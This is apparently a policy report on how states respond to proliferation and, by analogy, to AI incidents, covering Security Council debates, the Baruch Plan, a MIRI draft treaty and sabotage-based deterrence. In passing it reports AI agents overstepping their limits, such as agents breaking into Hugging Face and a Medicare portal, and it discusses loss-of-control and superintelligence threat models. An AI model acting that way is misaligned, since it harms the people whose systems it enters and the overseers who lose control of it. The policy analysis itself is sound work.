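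On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that was not yet operating. Israel said it had acted in self-defence, because Iraq would have used the reactor to make nuclear weapons. Twelve days later the Council unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter. The United States voted for the resolution only after making sure it contained no sanctions.

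Israel's strike on the Syrian reactor in September 2007 drew far less criticism. Israel did not admit to the strike until 2018, so it offered no legal argument at the time, and Syria denied the building was a reactor. The Council never condemned the strike. President Bush had refused Israel's request that the United States bomb the site because American intelligence had found a reactor but no weapons programme.

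Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites about a week later. Both reported to the Council under Article 51. Israel cited an imminent threat to its existence, and the United States said it had acted in collective self-defence to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium. Russian President Vladimir Putin called the attacks unprovoked aggression. China said they violated the Charter and condemned the bombing of sites under IAEA safeguards. French President Emmanuel Macron thought the aim legitimate but saw no legal framework for the American strikes. British ministers declined to say whether the American strikes were lawful.

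Macron's view is close to what France and Britain have said in general terms. In 2004 the British attorney general told parliament that international law allows force against an imminent attack but not against a more remote threat. France ruled out preventive self-defence in its 2019 paper on cyber operations. The American position is that a threat from weapons of mass destruction may be imminent even when the time and place of an attack are unknown. By that standard, almost any hostile nuclear programme could count as an imminent threat.

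The United States and Israel attacked Iran again in February 2026, during negotiations. Iran retaliated by attacking several neighbouring countries and effectively closing the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil. On 11 March the Council voted 13 to none to condemn Iran's attacks on its neighbours, with China and Russia abstaining. The resolution did not condemn the strikes that had started the war. A Russian draft that called on all sides to stop, without naming any of them, won only four votes. In the debate the next day, China strongly condemned the American and Israeli action. On 7 April China and Russia vetoed a draft resolution on protecting ships in the strait.

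The United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire the same day, but the American navy blockaded Iranian ports. Unlike interdiction under the PSI, a blockade does not need the consent of a ship's flag state. The General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression lists a blockade of another state's ports as an example, so the United States needs a right of self-defence to justify its blockade. China and Russia deny that it has that right.

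In June the United States and Iran reached a memorandum that required Iran, at a minimum, to dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States to waive but not permanently lift its sanctions (WPLG's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026)). Within days, Iran said that inspectors could not visit the bombed sites, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran says won't allow UN inspectors at bombed nuclear sites* (2026). The agreement soon collapsed in a dispute over the strait. By 1 December the American blockade was still in place and talks had been stuck for months, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). Israel's defence minister had meanwhile said, without giving details, that Iran was developing chemical weapons and that Israel would not allow it to have them.

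On 4 December Trump again defended the war as a way to destroy Iran's enrichment capacity and keep the country from getting nuclear weapons. The same day Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said Iran had been attacked three times during negotiations but was still willing to talk (Tiền Phong's *Tổng thống Iran kêu gọi Mỹ tiến hành vòng đàm phán mới*).

### Whether it slowed proliferation

Supporters of interdiction cite Libya most often. In October 2003 American and British intelligence learned that a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*, was carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Its owner agreed to divert it to Italy, where officials removed the parts. Two months later Libya gave up its weapons programmes. The seizure made it hard for Muammar Gaddafi's government to deny the programmes, but he had been negotiating with Britain and the United States since March, and he badly wanted an end to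 American sanctions. The seizure probably sped up a decision he was already considering.

National sanctions had their clearest effect on Iran between 2012 and 2015. American penalties on banks and an EU oil embargo, neither of which the Council had ordered, roughly halved Iran's oil exports. Iran then accepted the 2015 deal and shipped almost all its enriched uranium abroad. After 2018 the United States cut the oil exports even further, but Iran's uranium stockpile grew to more than 40 times the agreed limit. Unlike the later pressure, the earlier sanctions had come with UN sanctions, an offer of relief, and Russian and Chinese participation in the talks. Iran had also seen the United States go back on the 2015 deal.

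Outside pressure has done less against North Korea. The UN sanctions of 2016 and 2017 evidently hurt, because Kim Jong Un asked Trump for relief from them when they met in Hanoi in 2019. Since then the country has found other income. The FBI blamed North Korean hackers for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, nearly twice the monitoring team's highest estimate of what North Korean workers abroad earned that year. The coalition has not stopped North Korea from building weapons, though the country might have even more of them without the sanctions.

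The record of preventive strikes is mixed too. Syria is not known to have tried to build another reactor after the 2007 strike. In Iraq, however, the 1981 attack led Saddam Hussein to begin a secret and much larger weapons programme, according to Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a Norwegian political scientist who interviewed Iraqi scientists. Inspectors discovered the programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. Israel's defenders answer that the war might have gone very differently if Iraq had been running a reactor for nine years. Both claims may be true, since the strike removed one route to a bomb and gave Iraq a stronger reason to find another.

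The strikes of June 2025 badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants. The Pentagon estimated that they had set the programme back by up to two years, while American intelligence analysts had estimated months in an early assessment. The IAEA also lost track of the uranium Iran had already enriched (Security Council Report's December briefing, *Iran* (2025)). On 29 November 2026 Iran's nuclear chief said that the agency could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the attacks (The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026)). Iran may be further from a bomb than before the strikes because it has fewer working centrifuges. But nobody outside Iran can confirm where all its highly enriched uranium is, and a small hidden plant could enrich it to weapons grade fairly quickly.

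## What the major powers say about responding to AI incidents

The major powers have discussed AI in the Security Council since July 2023. At the five main meetings up to the end of November 2026, they described many dangers, but no major power is known to have said what it would do if another country's AI system caused an incident. Their votes and conduct are therefore as important as their speeches for judging how they might respond.

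### The first three meetings

The United Kingdom convened the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States convened the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). Most speakers in 2023 kept to general principles. China said that AI should not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told members that governments could not leave AI's development "solely to private-sector actors", according to the United Nations' *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*. Russia doubted that the Council was the right place to discuss AI and wanted experts to discuss it elsewhere first.

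Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, chaired the second meeting, where 19 people spoke in a little over two hours, according to Digital Watch's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024). The Biden administration wanted the UN to discuss AI. In March 2024 it had sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on the subject, which called for safe and trustworthy systems and passed without a vote. More than 120 countries co-sponsored it, including China. But the resolution was not binding and created no institution, so it doesn't show that Washington would have accepted an authority over US companies.

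South Korea held the third meeting on 24 September 2025. By then Donald Trump was president again, and the American position had hardened. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Council that the UN would not dictate American policy on AI, according to an approving summary of his speech in the Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*. He was blunter at a summit in New Delhi the following February, saying, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (quoted in AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026)). He offered "real AI sovereignty" as the alternative (the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026)), which in practice meant that allies would build up their own AI with American technology.

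### The meeting of 23 September 2026

France convened the fourth meeting after the summer's incidents, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. It was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026). A European diplomat told reporters beforehand that a loss of control over AI fell "squarely within the Security Council's mandate" (*AI leaders to brief UN*, The Straits Times). If other members accepted that, a state harmed by a runaway agent would not have to argue that the Council could hear its case.

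The most detailed proposals about incidents, reported in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), came from the invited speakers, none of whom represented a government. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way of reporting one. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts to have secure channels for sharing new threats. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a notification system for incidents that matter to global security. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face suggested requiring companies to share full agent traces, the records of what an agent did at each step. Delangue's proposal is the most demanding, and it would have helped Norland, the invented state with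 the stalled port, the most.

Kratsios again spoke for the United States. He said that rapid progress was no reason to pause AI's development or "to constrain it with new global governance structures", and that discussion in the Council must not "drift towards global governance", according to dpa-AFX. He thought bodies like the Council should share best practices so that states could build their own expertise. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he said, according to The Indian Express. This is a good argument against letting diplomats write technical rules, but a weaker one against an expert body, since the IAEA employs inspectors because the diplomats on its Board can't measure uranium themselves. If states only shared best practices, a government could also refuse to answer any question about a particular incident.

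Trump and Xi approved the incident channel in the same week as Kratsios's speech, so Washington did not oppose all cooperation on incidents. The United States was willing to exchange warnings with one rival by agreement, but it refused to give an international body any say.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. "Emergency response" could mean an alert, a team of engineers or a duty to switch a system off, and Fu is not reported to have said which he meant. He spent more of his speech on the United States, though he referred only to "certain major Powers" that wanted to keep their technological lead through monopoly. He also said big technology companies should accept legal regulation and public oversight. No treaty regulates those companies directly, so for now the regulation would have to come from national law.

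Russia objected to the forum. Its deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, said that Western states dominated the Council and might use it to impose rules that protected their lead in AI, while Africa, Asia and Latin America had too few seats to be heard. RAPSI, a Russian legal news agency, reports that he wanted the UN's new Global Mechanism on cyber security to deal with AI-enabled cyberattacks and a group of government experts in Geneva to deal with autonomous weapons. He wanted any wider dialogue to be between states and proceed by consensus.

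Repkin's objection to the Council's unbalanced membership was reasonable, but the membership was just as unbalanced in 2022, when Russia asked the Council to investigate American-funded laboratories in Ukraine. The Global Mechanism would suit Russia after an incident because any state can block its decisions. A dialogue confined to states would also exclude the companies, which hold most of the evidence.

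More promisingly, Repkin said that states should take proper measures to prevent and stop violations of international law in the development and use of the technology. Applied to civilian AI agents, this would come close to the duty of due diligence that governments dispute in cyberspace. But he had just been talking about limits on weapons, so it would be rash to treat the remark as an offer.

The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, asked for rigorous testing, more openness from companies and stronger defences against "AI-enabled incidents". His full speech, published by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office as *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), contains nothing about complaints, referral or penalties. Barrot went further and called for international regulation. According to the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, he compared the moment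 to the start of the atomic age and said the world must regulate AI as it had regulated the atom. Regulating the atom took longer than he made it sound. The IAEA opened twelve years after Hiroshima, the Non-Proliferation Treaty took another eleven, and France did not join the treaty until 1992.

### The debate of 24 November 2026

Latvia, which held the presidency in November, chose a broader subject for its open debate, how new technology affects conflict resolution. According to Yeni Şafak's *Latvia sets AI focus for first-ever UN Security Council presidency*, Latvia's ambassador had already said that the Council did not intend to set global rules for AI, which was a task for the General Assembly. President Edgars Rinkēvičs, who chaired the debate, still called for tests before release, independent evaluation and an exchange of information about incidents, the Latvian site mixnews.lv reported.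 Such an exchange would be notification, but he is not reported to have proposed who should send the information or how soon.

António Guterres told the members that they had "a special duty" to stop competition over new technology from endangering peace. Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) adds that a push by about 100 countries for talks on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons had failed in Geneva the week before. In September, Repkin had praised the experts there for agreeing by consensus on a report with a working definition of such weapons.

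Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, argued that the foundations of international security, including the UN Charter, international law and the responsibility of states, remained as relevant as ever, according to TASS's *Pillars of international security remain relevant despite technological changes*. This seems inconsistent with Russia's long campaign for a new treaty on cyber security. If existing law is enough for AI, it is hard to see why it should not be enough for computer intrusions, many of which now involve AI.

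India wants a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. Its ambassador, Parvathaneni Harish, said that terrorists' misuse of AI was "a matter of grave concern" and supported cooperation through the UN that takes national priorities into account. ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026) also reports his objection to governments that use export controls and licences for strategic advantage. He asked for more permanent and elected seats on the Council. India shares Russia's complaint about the Council's membership, but wants to enlarge the Council rather than remove AI from its agenda.

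Six days before the debate, an informal group of experts on technology, peace and security, set up by Latvia and Greece, met for the first time. Researchers at New York University's Center on International Cooperation had recommended this sort of modest step in *Aware but Unwired*, published on 9 September. The paper describes five gaps in the Council's work on AI. Members have no regular access to technical experts, and they do not consistently consider AI when they discuss particular countries. Existing bodies struggle to establish who is responsible for AI-related harm. The Council has hardly worked out when such harm would count as a threat to the peace under Article 39 of the Charter, and it uses AI less in its own work than other parts of the UN do. The researchers thought the permanent members were too divided to create a formal new body, so they advised using existing ones better.

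The serious gaps for an AI incident are those over responsibility and Article 39. Experts could explain to the Council what an agent's logs would show, which would make a vague denial harder to sustain, but they could not make a government produce the logs. An agreed view of Article 39 would save an injured state one argument, but the Council did not need one in 2014, when it declared Ebola a threat to the peace because its members wanted to act.

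### The scientific panel, the Global Dialogue and China's proposal

The General Assembly has gone further than the Council, over American objections. In August 2025 it adopted, without a vote, a resolution creating two bodies for civilian AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel has 40 members who assess research on AI's risks and benefits. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together once a year, and the resolution scheduled its first two sessions for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027.

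When the UN General Assembly appointed the members of its scientific panel on AI in February 2026, the United States asked for a vote and lost by 117 to two, with two abstentions. Only Paraguay voted with it, while China, Russia and America's European allies voted in favour. The American delegate said that the panel overstepped the UN's mandate, although it cannot demand records or tell governments what to do. In September, according to Asharq Al-Awsat, the panel found that the Hugging Face break-in, an incident involving an American company, offered no assurance that people could reliably control such AI systems.

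In Shanghai in July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization and offered the city as its headquarters. China presented it as a way to spread AI to developing countries and bring national rules closer together. The proposal did not include inspectors or a procedure for complaints. Basing the organisation in Shanghai would give China influence over standards, but a country harmed by a Chinese AI agent would have little reason to expect the organisation to investigate impartially.

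### What each power has and has not said

The table applies the four steps to AI incidents, using public statements and conduct up to early December 2026.

| Power | Notify | Consult | Refer | Enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Agreed to a channel with China; no known promise to other states | Holds a dialogue with China; has not said it would answer for a company's incident | Has not said; opposes any Council role in governing AI | Restricts chip exports on its own; has not tied this to an incident |
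| China | Agreed to the same channel | Favours dialogue and cross-border cooperation; has not offered access to records | Has not said | Objects to American chip controls; has not said what it would do itself |
| Russia | Has not said | Prefers the Global Mechanism, by consensus | Prefers other forums; has not ruled out a complaint of its own | Has not said |
| United Kingdom | Wants developers to report quickly; has not promised to warn other states | Works with foreign AI institutes and cyber agencies | Has not said | Has not said |
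| France | Has not said | Wants an international framework; has given no procedure | Convened the Council on AI risks; has not said it would refer an incident | Seeks EU sanctions over the refrigerator attack, without having blamed AI |
| EU | Makes some developers report to its AI Office; has not said it would warn outsiders | Has not said | Cannot, because it is not a UN member | Can fine developers and sanction hackers; has not said when it would do so over AI |
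| India | Has not said | Favours cooperation through the UN | Has not said; wants a larger Council | Objects to export controls used for advantage |

The referral column has the fewest entries. Some governments may not have thought about it, but staying silent also has advantages. A government that promised to refer serious incidents would have to choose between breaking the promise and accusing an ally, as Australia might have had to do over the Medicare portal.

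Britain has said the most about incidents, partly because one of its own agencies had one. In *Artificial intelligence update*, a written statement to parliament on 7 September, the minister for AI, Narayan (2026), listed the AI Security Institute alongside OpenAI and Anthropic as a source of the summer's incidents. The institute had stopped the activity, investigated and published the results. Because the institute is part of the government, Britain could not answer a foreign complaint about it by blaming a private company, as Washington could over OpenAI. Narayan said that known security measures and comprehensive monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". He also announced money for a national capability to respond to incidents with AI agents, and said that no country could deal with the risks alone.

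Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to take the matter to the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027. He told the General Assembly that Britain could be an "honest broker" and win agreement on a single set of global principles, according to the Otago Daily Times' *UK ready to lead global push on AI standards*. On 30 November he called for a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, including that developers be "quick to report incidents". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) does not extend this duty to governments. The G20 includes the United States, China, Russia, India and the EU, none of which has a formal veto there. But it works by consensus and its declarations are not binding, so any agreement would depend on each member's willingness to keep it.

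On the same day, Burnham said the speed and nature of a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions suggested that the attackers had used AI tools, though investigations were continuing. He ordered an inquiry and a review of every department's cyber defences. His office named no suspect and announced no diplomatic step. Britain may be waiting for evidence, but its first response, like Australia's, was domestic.

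The EU's role is unusual because it can act against companies more easily than at the UN. António Costa, the president of the European Council, spoke at the 2025 debate, and the United Nations lists him as an invited guest. The EU could not bring a case to the Security Council itself, so a member state would have to do it. Since 2019, the EU has been able to sanction people and organisations for cyberattacks, but all 27 governments must agree to each sanction.

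### Voluntary promises and chip controls

The United States argued against international rules and also avoided binding rules at home. On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord in which the companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court, and the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". An auditor might discover an intrusion that a company had missed or hidden, but the reported terms do not require anyone to warn the affected country.

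Washington relies on compulsion to limit Chinese access to computing power. On 16 November the Commerce Department extended its chip controls to computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains how the rule works. Anyone who knows that controlled chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world needs an American licence if the centre provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022. The rule can also apply to chips already installed if the data centre later starts serving such a customer.

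The stated aim was to stop foreign actors from using American technology "to threaten U.S. national security and foreign policy interests", as quoted in Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026) connects the rule with the suspected diversion of Nvidia chips to China through a company in Singapore. Although the rule does not appear to have been a response to an AI incident, it shows what the United States could do after one without anyone else's agreement. The United States can refuse a licence in days, and no other permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto the refusal. But chip controls do nothing about a model that is already running, and they punish Chinese companies that had no part in the incident along with any that did.

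### Principle or interest

On nuclear weapons, Washington pressed for North Korea and Iran to be referred to the UN Security Council, while Beijing often resisted referral or weakened the measures that followed. On AI, Washington resists international authority and Beijing supports a role for the UN. Both governments describe their positions as matters of principle. Another explanation is that, out of self-interest, each resists an authority that others are likely to use against it and accepts one that will mostly judge other countries.

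The American principle is national sovereignty. At a Council debate in May 2026, State Department official Michael DeSombre said that American foreign policy was "no longer beholden to a network of international institutions" (quoted in the United Nations' *Amid Relentless Conflict, Crisis, UN Remains Beacon of Hope*). Four months later his government sponsored the IAEA resolution that reported Iran to the Council. An American official could fairly defend both positions by saying that the resolution enforced a commitment Iran had already made by treaty to accept inspections, whereas no state has accepted international control of AI.

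That reply does not cover everything Washington has done, because in two cases the United States has accepted cross-border authority that it expected to direct. In September 2025 Trump told the General Assembly that he would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system, and that he hoped the UN would help. This would be new international oversight of a kind the United States rejected in 2001. The next day, Kratsios told the Council that the United States rejected global governance of AI. The chip rule is also hard to reconcile with a general respect for sovereignty, because it gives an office in Washington authority over a data centre in Malaysia.

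Trump's dislike of international institutions explains the change in the American position after Biden left office better than self-interest alone. American companies led the field under both presidents. In September 2024 Biden's diplomats joined the consensus on a UN agreement that promised the scientific panel, but seventeen months later Trump's diplomats voted against appointing its members. The panel has no power to compel anyone, so fear of what it might do to American companies is a weak reason to oppose it.

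A preference for discussion at the UN over coercion by it would explain most of China's positions. China has asked the UN to host talks on AI, share the technology and prepare for emergencies. It has not asked the Council to judge or penalise anyone over AI, and it resisted the UN doing so in many nuclear cases. Its foreign minister, Wang Yi, told the same debate in May that military action which bypassed the Council was unacceptable.

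China has resisted international scrutiny when it was itself the likely subject. In 2020 it kept COVID-19 off the Security Council's programme during its presidency, and in 2021 it refused a WHO audit of laboratories in Wuhan, though the audit would have been an inquiry rather than a penalty. It has supported referring cases to the Council when a larger interest was at stake, as with North Korea in 2003 and Iran in 2006. Supporting the UN on AI has few drawbacks for China. Most UN members are developing countries that want access to the technology, and the debates leave the United States isolated.

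The explanation from interest also doesn't easily account for China's and Russia's votes against reporting Syria in 2011, since nobody was going to use the IAEA's authority over Syria against either of them. A broader definition of interest could include protecting partners and avoiding precedents, but it could then explain almost any vote after the event and would predict very little.

A leading power can support international control that leaves its lead in place for long enough. In 1946 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it proposed an international authority that would own or control dangerous nuclear plants everywhere. Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan, insisted that no state should be able to veto the punishment of violators. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which would have required it to admit inspectors and give up its own bomb project before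 the Americans gave up their bombs.

Bessent's accusations against Chinese models in November 2026 were a small test of whether Washington simply wanted authority over others. If it did, it had a reason to ask for an international inquiry into the developers he blamed. It is not known to have asked for one. It may have lacked evidence or expected a Chinese veto. But any general power to examine a Chinese developer's records would probably have applied to OpenAI's as well. The nuclear treaty exempts the permanent members' weapons, but an AI inquiry could not easily do the same, because exempting American and Chinese companies would leave few important developers to examine.

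## Proposed mechanisms for escalating the response to AI incidents

Researchers, former officials and technology executives, rather than the major powers, have written the detailed proposals for escalating from a mild response to a strong one after an AI incident. The proposals differ on who detects an incident, who decides what it means, what vote is required, which responses are allowed, and what happens when the accused is a major power. The boldest answer to that last question is in Bernard Baruch's 1946 proposal for international control of atomic energy, made when only the United States had the atomic bomb.

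### The Baruch Plan

President Harry Truman had chosen Baruch, a financier, to represent the United States on the UN's new Atomic Energy Commission. In his speech to the commission on 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed an International Atomic Development Authority. It would own or manage every atomic activity that could endanger other countries, and license and inspect the rest. This would have made violations simpler to detect, because only the Authority could lawfully run a dangerous plant. Inspectors who found anyone else running one would not have to establish what it was for.

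The treaty would have fixed penalties in advance for a list of violations, including possessing a bomb or the material for one, interfering with the Authority's work, seizing one of its plants and running a dangerous project without a licence. Baruch thought punishment had to be quick, because a government that seized a plant might make a bomb within 12 months. He therefore wanted "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements", though only for atomic violations.

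He did not say what majority would be enough to punish a violator, and the commission's first report did not settle this either. Extracts held by the National Library of New Zealand state that the permanent members' unanimity rule "shall have no relation to the work of the international control agency". According to a note beside them, the commission never specified how the agency would relate to the Security Council.

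Baruch had based his plan on an American government report by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, but according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), the automatic punishment he proposed went much further than they had recommended. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates received the speech warmly but then privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

In July 1946 the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, said that under the Soviet plan the Security Council would act against violators and impose sanctions if necessary, according to Papers Past's *Atomic Energy*, a newspaper report of the time. The Soviet Union could then have vetoed any sanctions against itself. On 30 December he objected that the commission's report did not place atomic control within the Security Council system, that its proposals on the veto amounted to revising the UN Charter, and that a ban on atomic weapons should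 have come first, according to the Australian Delegation, United Nations' *Cablegram UN1072* (1946).

The commission adopted the report that day by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, 1946). The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In February 1947, Gromyko told the Council that the American proposals were one-sided and aimed at a monopoly (UN Security Council, *Hundred and sixth meeting*, 1947). He also complained that the Americans had delayed a ban for eight months by making it depend on their control system.

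His legal objection was strong. An amendment to the Charter needs ratification by all five permanent members, so the Soviet Union could not lose its veto without its consent. It could have promised by treaty not to use the veto in atomic cases, but its vote would still have counted if it broke the promise. The order of the steps also favoured the United States, which would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. Baruch answered that earlier attempts simply to renounce weapons had failed, and that no country would give up a winning weapon in return for words alone.

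The veto was probably not the main reason the plan failed. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, shows that he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection in November 1946, provided it remained within the Security Council system. But in August 1945 he had started a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko concluded forty years later that Stalin would never have given it up. Even without a veto, the other powers would have had to carry out the punishment, and punishing a country as strong as the Soviet Union could have meant war.

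### An AI agency modelled on the IAEA

In May 2023 Sam Altman and two other leaders of OpenAI proposed an agency like the IAEA to oversee projects to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The agency would inspect systems, require audits and restrict the use of dangerous models. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the idea the following month, but said that only member states could create such an agency. In 2024 his advisory body on AI left the question open, to be reconsidered if the risks grew.

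These proposals cover inspection in more detail than voting. An AI agency that copied the IAEA could find a breach by simple majority and refer it to the Security Council, where an accused permanent member could still veto any measures. If the agency also copied the permanent members' exemption from safeguards, its safeguards would not cover the countries where the leading AI developers are based.

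Critics also doubt that inspectors would have anything to measure, since uranium leaves traces but anyone can copy a model onto a disk. Altman and his colleagues suggested tracking computing power and energy use, which large projects cannot easily hide. They also proposed that companies first follow the agency's likely rules voluntarily, and that national laws come next. Tracking computing power would probably help inspectors find a secret training project, but it would have done little about the Medicare intrusion, because OpenAI was not hiding its computers and the problem was how an agent behaved on them. Inspectors would need the right to read the developer's logs to check an agent's behavior.

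Altman has since made a more modest request. In September 2026 he asked the Security Council for secure channels, which would not need an inspectorate.

### The draft agreement of November 2025

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, has worked out in the most detail what inspectors would count. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a full draft treaty with a commentary on each article. Scher and colleagues believe that superintelligence built with anything like present methods could cause human extinction, and their treaty would stop anyone from building it, probably for decades.

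The main limits apply to training, the computation that produces a model. Developers could not use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, which some 2025 models had already exceeded, and would need permission to use more than 10^22. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. The commentary compares this to the IAEA's monitoring of nuclear sites, which uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals.

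National intelligence services would do much of the detecting. A Coalition Technical Body would collect their information and monitor declared sites, and the parties would offer asylum to whistleblowers. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, would make the main decisions by consensus. A dispute would go through these steps:

1. A party with a concern notifies the other state, which must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days.
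2. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the party may ask the Executive Council for help or for a challenge inspection. If the Council agrees by consensus, the state must open the site within 24 hours to inspectors whom both sides have approved.
3. If the Council finds a violation, it may require more monitoring or the surrender of hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions".

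The draft's Executive Council is meant to emulate the Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The resemblance is slight, because the Board can outvote a state that objects, while the Council decides by consensus, with no exception for an accused member. If China suspected a violation at an American data centre, the United States could refuse the inspection and presumably block a finding.

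China could then turn to Article XII, on protective actions. This allows any party with "credible evidence" that someone is building superintelligence in breach of the treaty to act alone by sabotaging the project, seizing chips or attacking facilities. Force must be necessary and proportionate, and except in emergencies the party must first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. It must also publish its purpose and the conditions for stopping, and the other parties promise not to retaliate. The Executive Council reviews the action only afterwards, and China could veto the result of a review of its own action. A dispute between the two strongest members could therefore go from a blocked inspection to an attack without anyone else having judged the evidence.

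Most governments would probably object to this article. Many of them reject force against a danger that is not imminent, and Article 103 of the UN Charter gives a state's Charter obligations priority over those under any other treaty. The draft also allows attacks on countries that never joined it. Scher and colleagues reply that states will act to protect themselves whatever a treaty allows. They argue that explicit rules strengthen deterrence and make misuse easier to limit, and they hope the short deadlines will persuade states to wait for a ruling.

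The draft makes better use of the veto before training begins. A training run above the lower limit needs written approval from both the American and the Chinese inspectors at the site, so either side can block it. The veto then stops the risky activity rather than the response to it, much as snapback made a veto restore sanctions instead of preventing them. The technical body could also pause a run that showed worrying behaviour, although the United States or China could veto the pause.

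The political objection is that neither Washington nor Beijing wants such a treaty. The drafters admit this, but reply that a 10 per cent chance of extinction should be enough to change leaders' minds once they understand it, and they suggest starting with smaller transparency measures. Their argument will persuade only governments that accept the estimate, on which experts differ widely. The treaty would also do little for Norland, the invented state with the stalled port, because an agent running on a model trained within the treaty's limits could still stop the cranes.

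### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) argues that rival powers could restrain each other without a treaty. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They expect that a major power would sabotage a rival's AI project if the rival seemed likely to gain a permanent advantage through superintelligence or lose control of it. Knowing this, neither side would risk starting such a project. The paper calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

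Intelligence services would detect the project, and each government would decide for itself whether it was dangerous. The possible responses escalate from spying to covert sabotage, then open sabotage, and finally armed attack, which the proposal describes as probably unnecessary. An accused major power poses no difficulty for the proposal, which is designed mainly for use against major powers. But it does not specify what evidence would justify an attack, and its table of difficult problems includes defining the thresholds.

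That omission would matter after an incident. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a nervous rival might have taken the break-in as proof that an American company was losing control of its systems, while the company might have seen it as a mistake it was already correcting. Sabotage at that point could have destroyed records investigators needed and made it harder for the company to contain the agents.

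*Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence promising but points out serious weaknesses. Deterrence could lead to military escalation, and it would probably slow AI development rather than stop it permanently. If projects became resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, states could threaten them only with missiles, which would be dangerously unstable.

Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate much of this criticism. They want governments to agree in advance on how they would interpret each kind of sabotage, and to build data centres far from cities. They argue that moving an AI project underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and still leave it vulnerable to spies and disloyal staff. They do not expect the standoff to last for decades, and they say they are describing a situation that already exists rather than proposing one. That defence is incomplete,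 because they also advise states to improve their ability to sabotage projects.

To keep the standoff stable, the paper recommends formal understandings against fortifying data centres and inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. Rivals would have to negotiate both, which also weakens the claim that the proposal would work "without lengthy treaty negotiations".

### Plans for an AI emergency

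*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) presents eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response. An assessor works through them in order and reaches one of three results: *escalate*, if countries must coordinate; *alert*, if they should share information or offer help; or *discard*, if no international response is needed.

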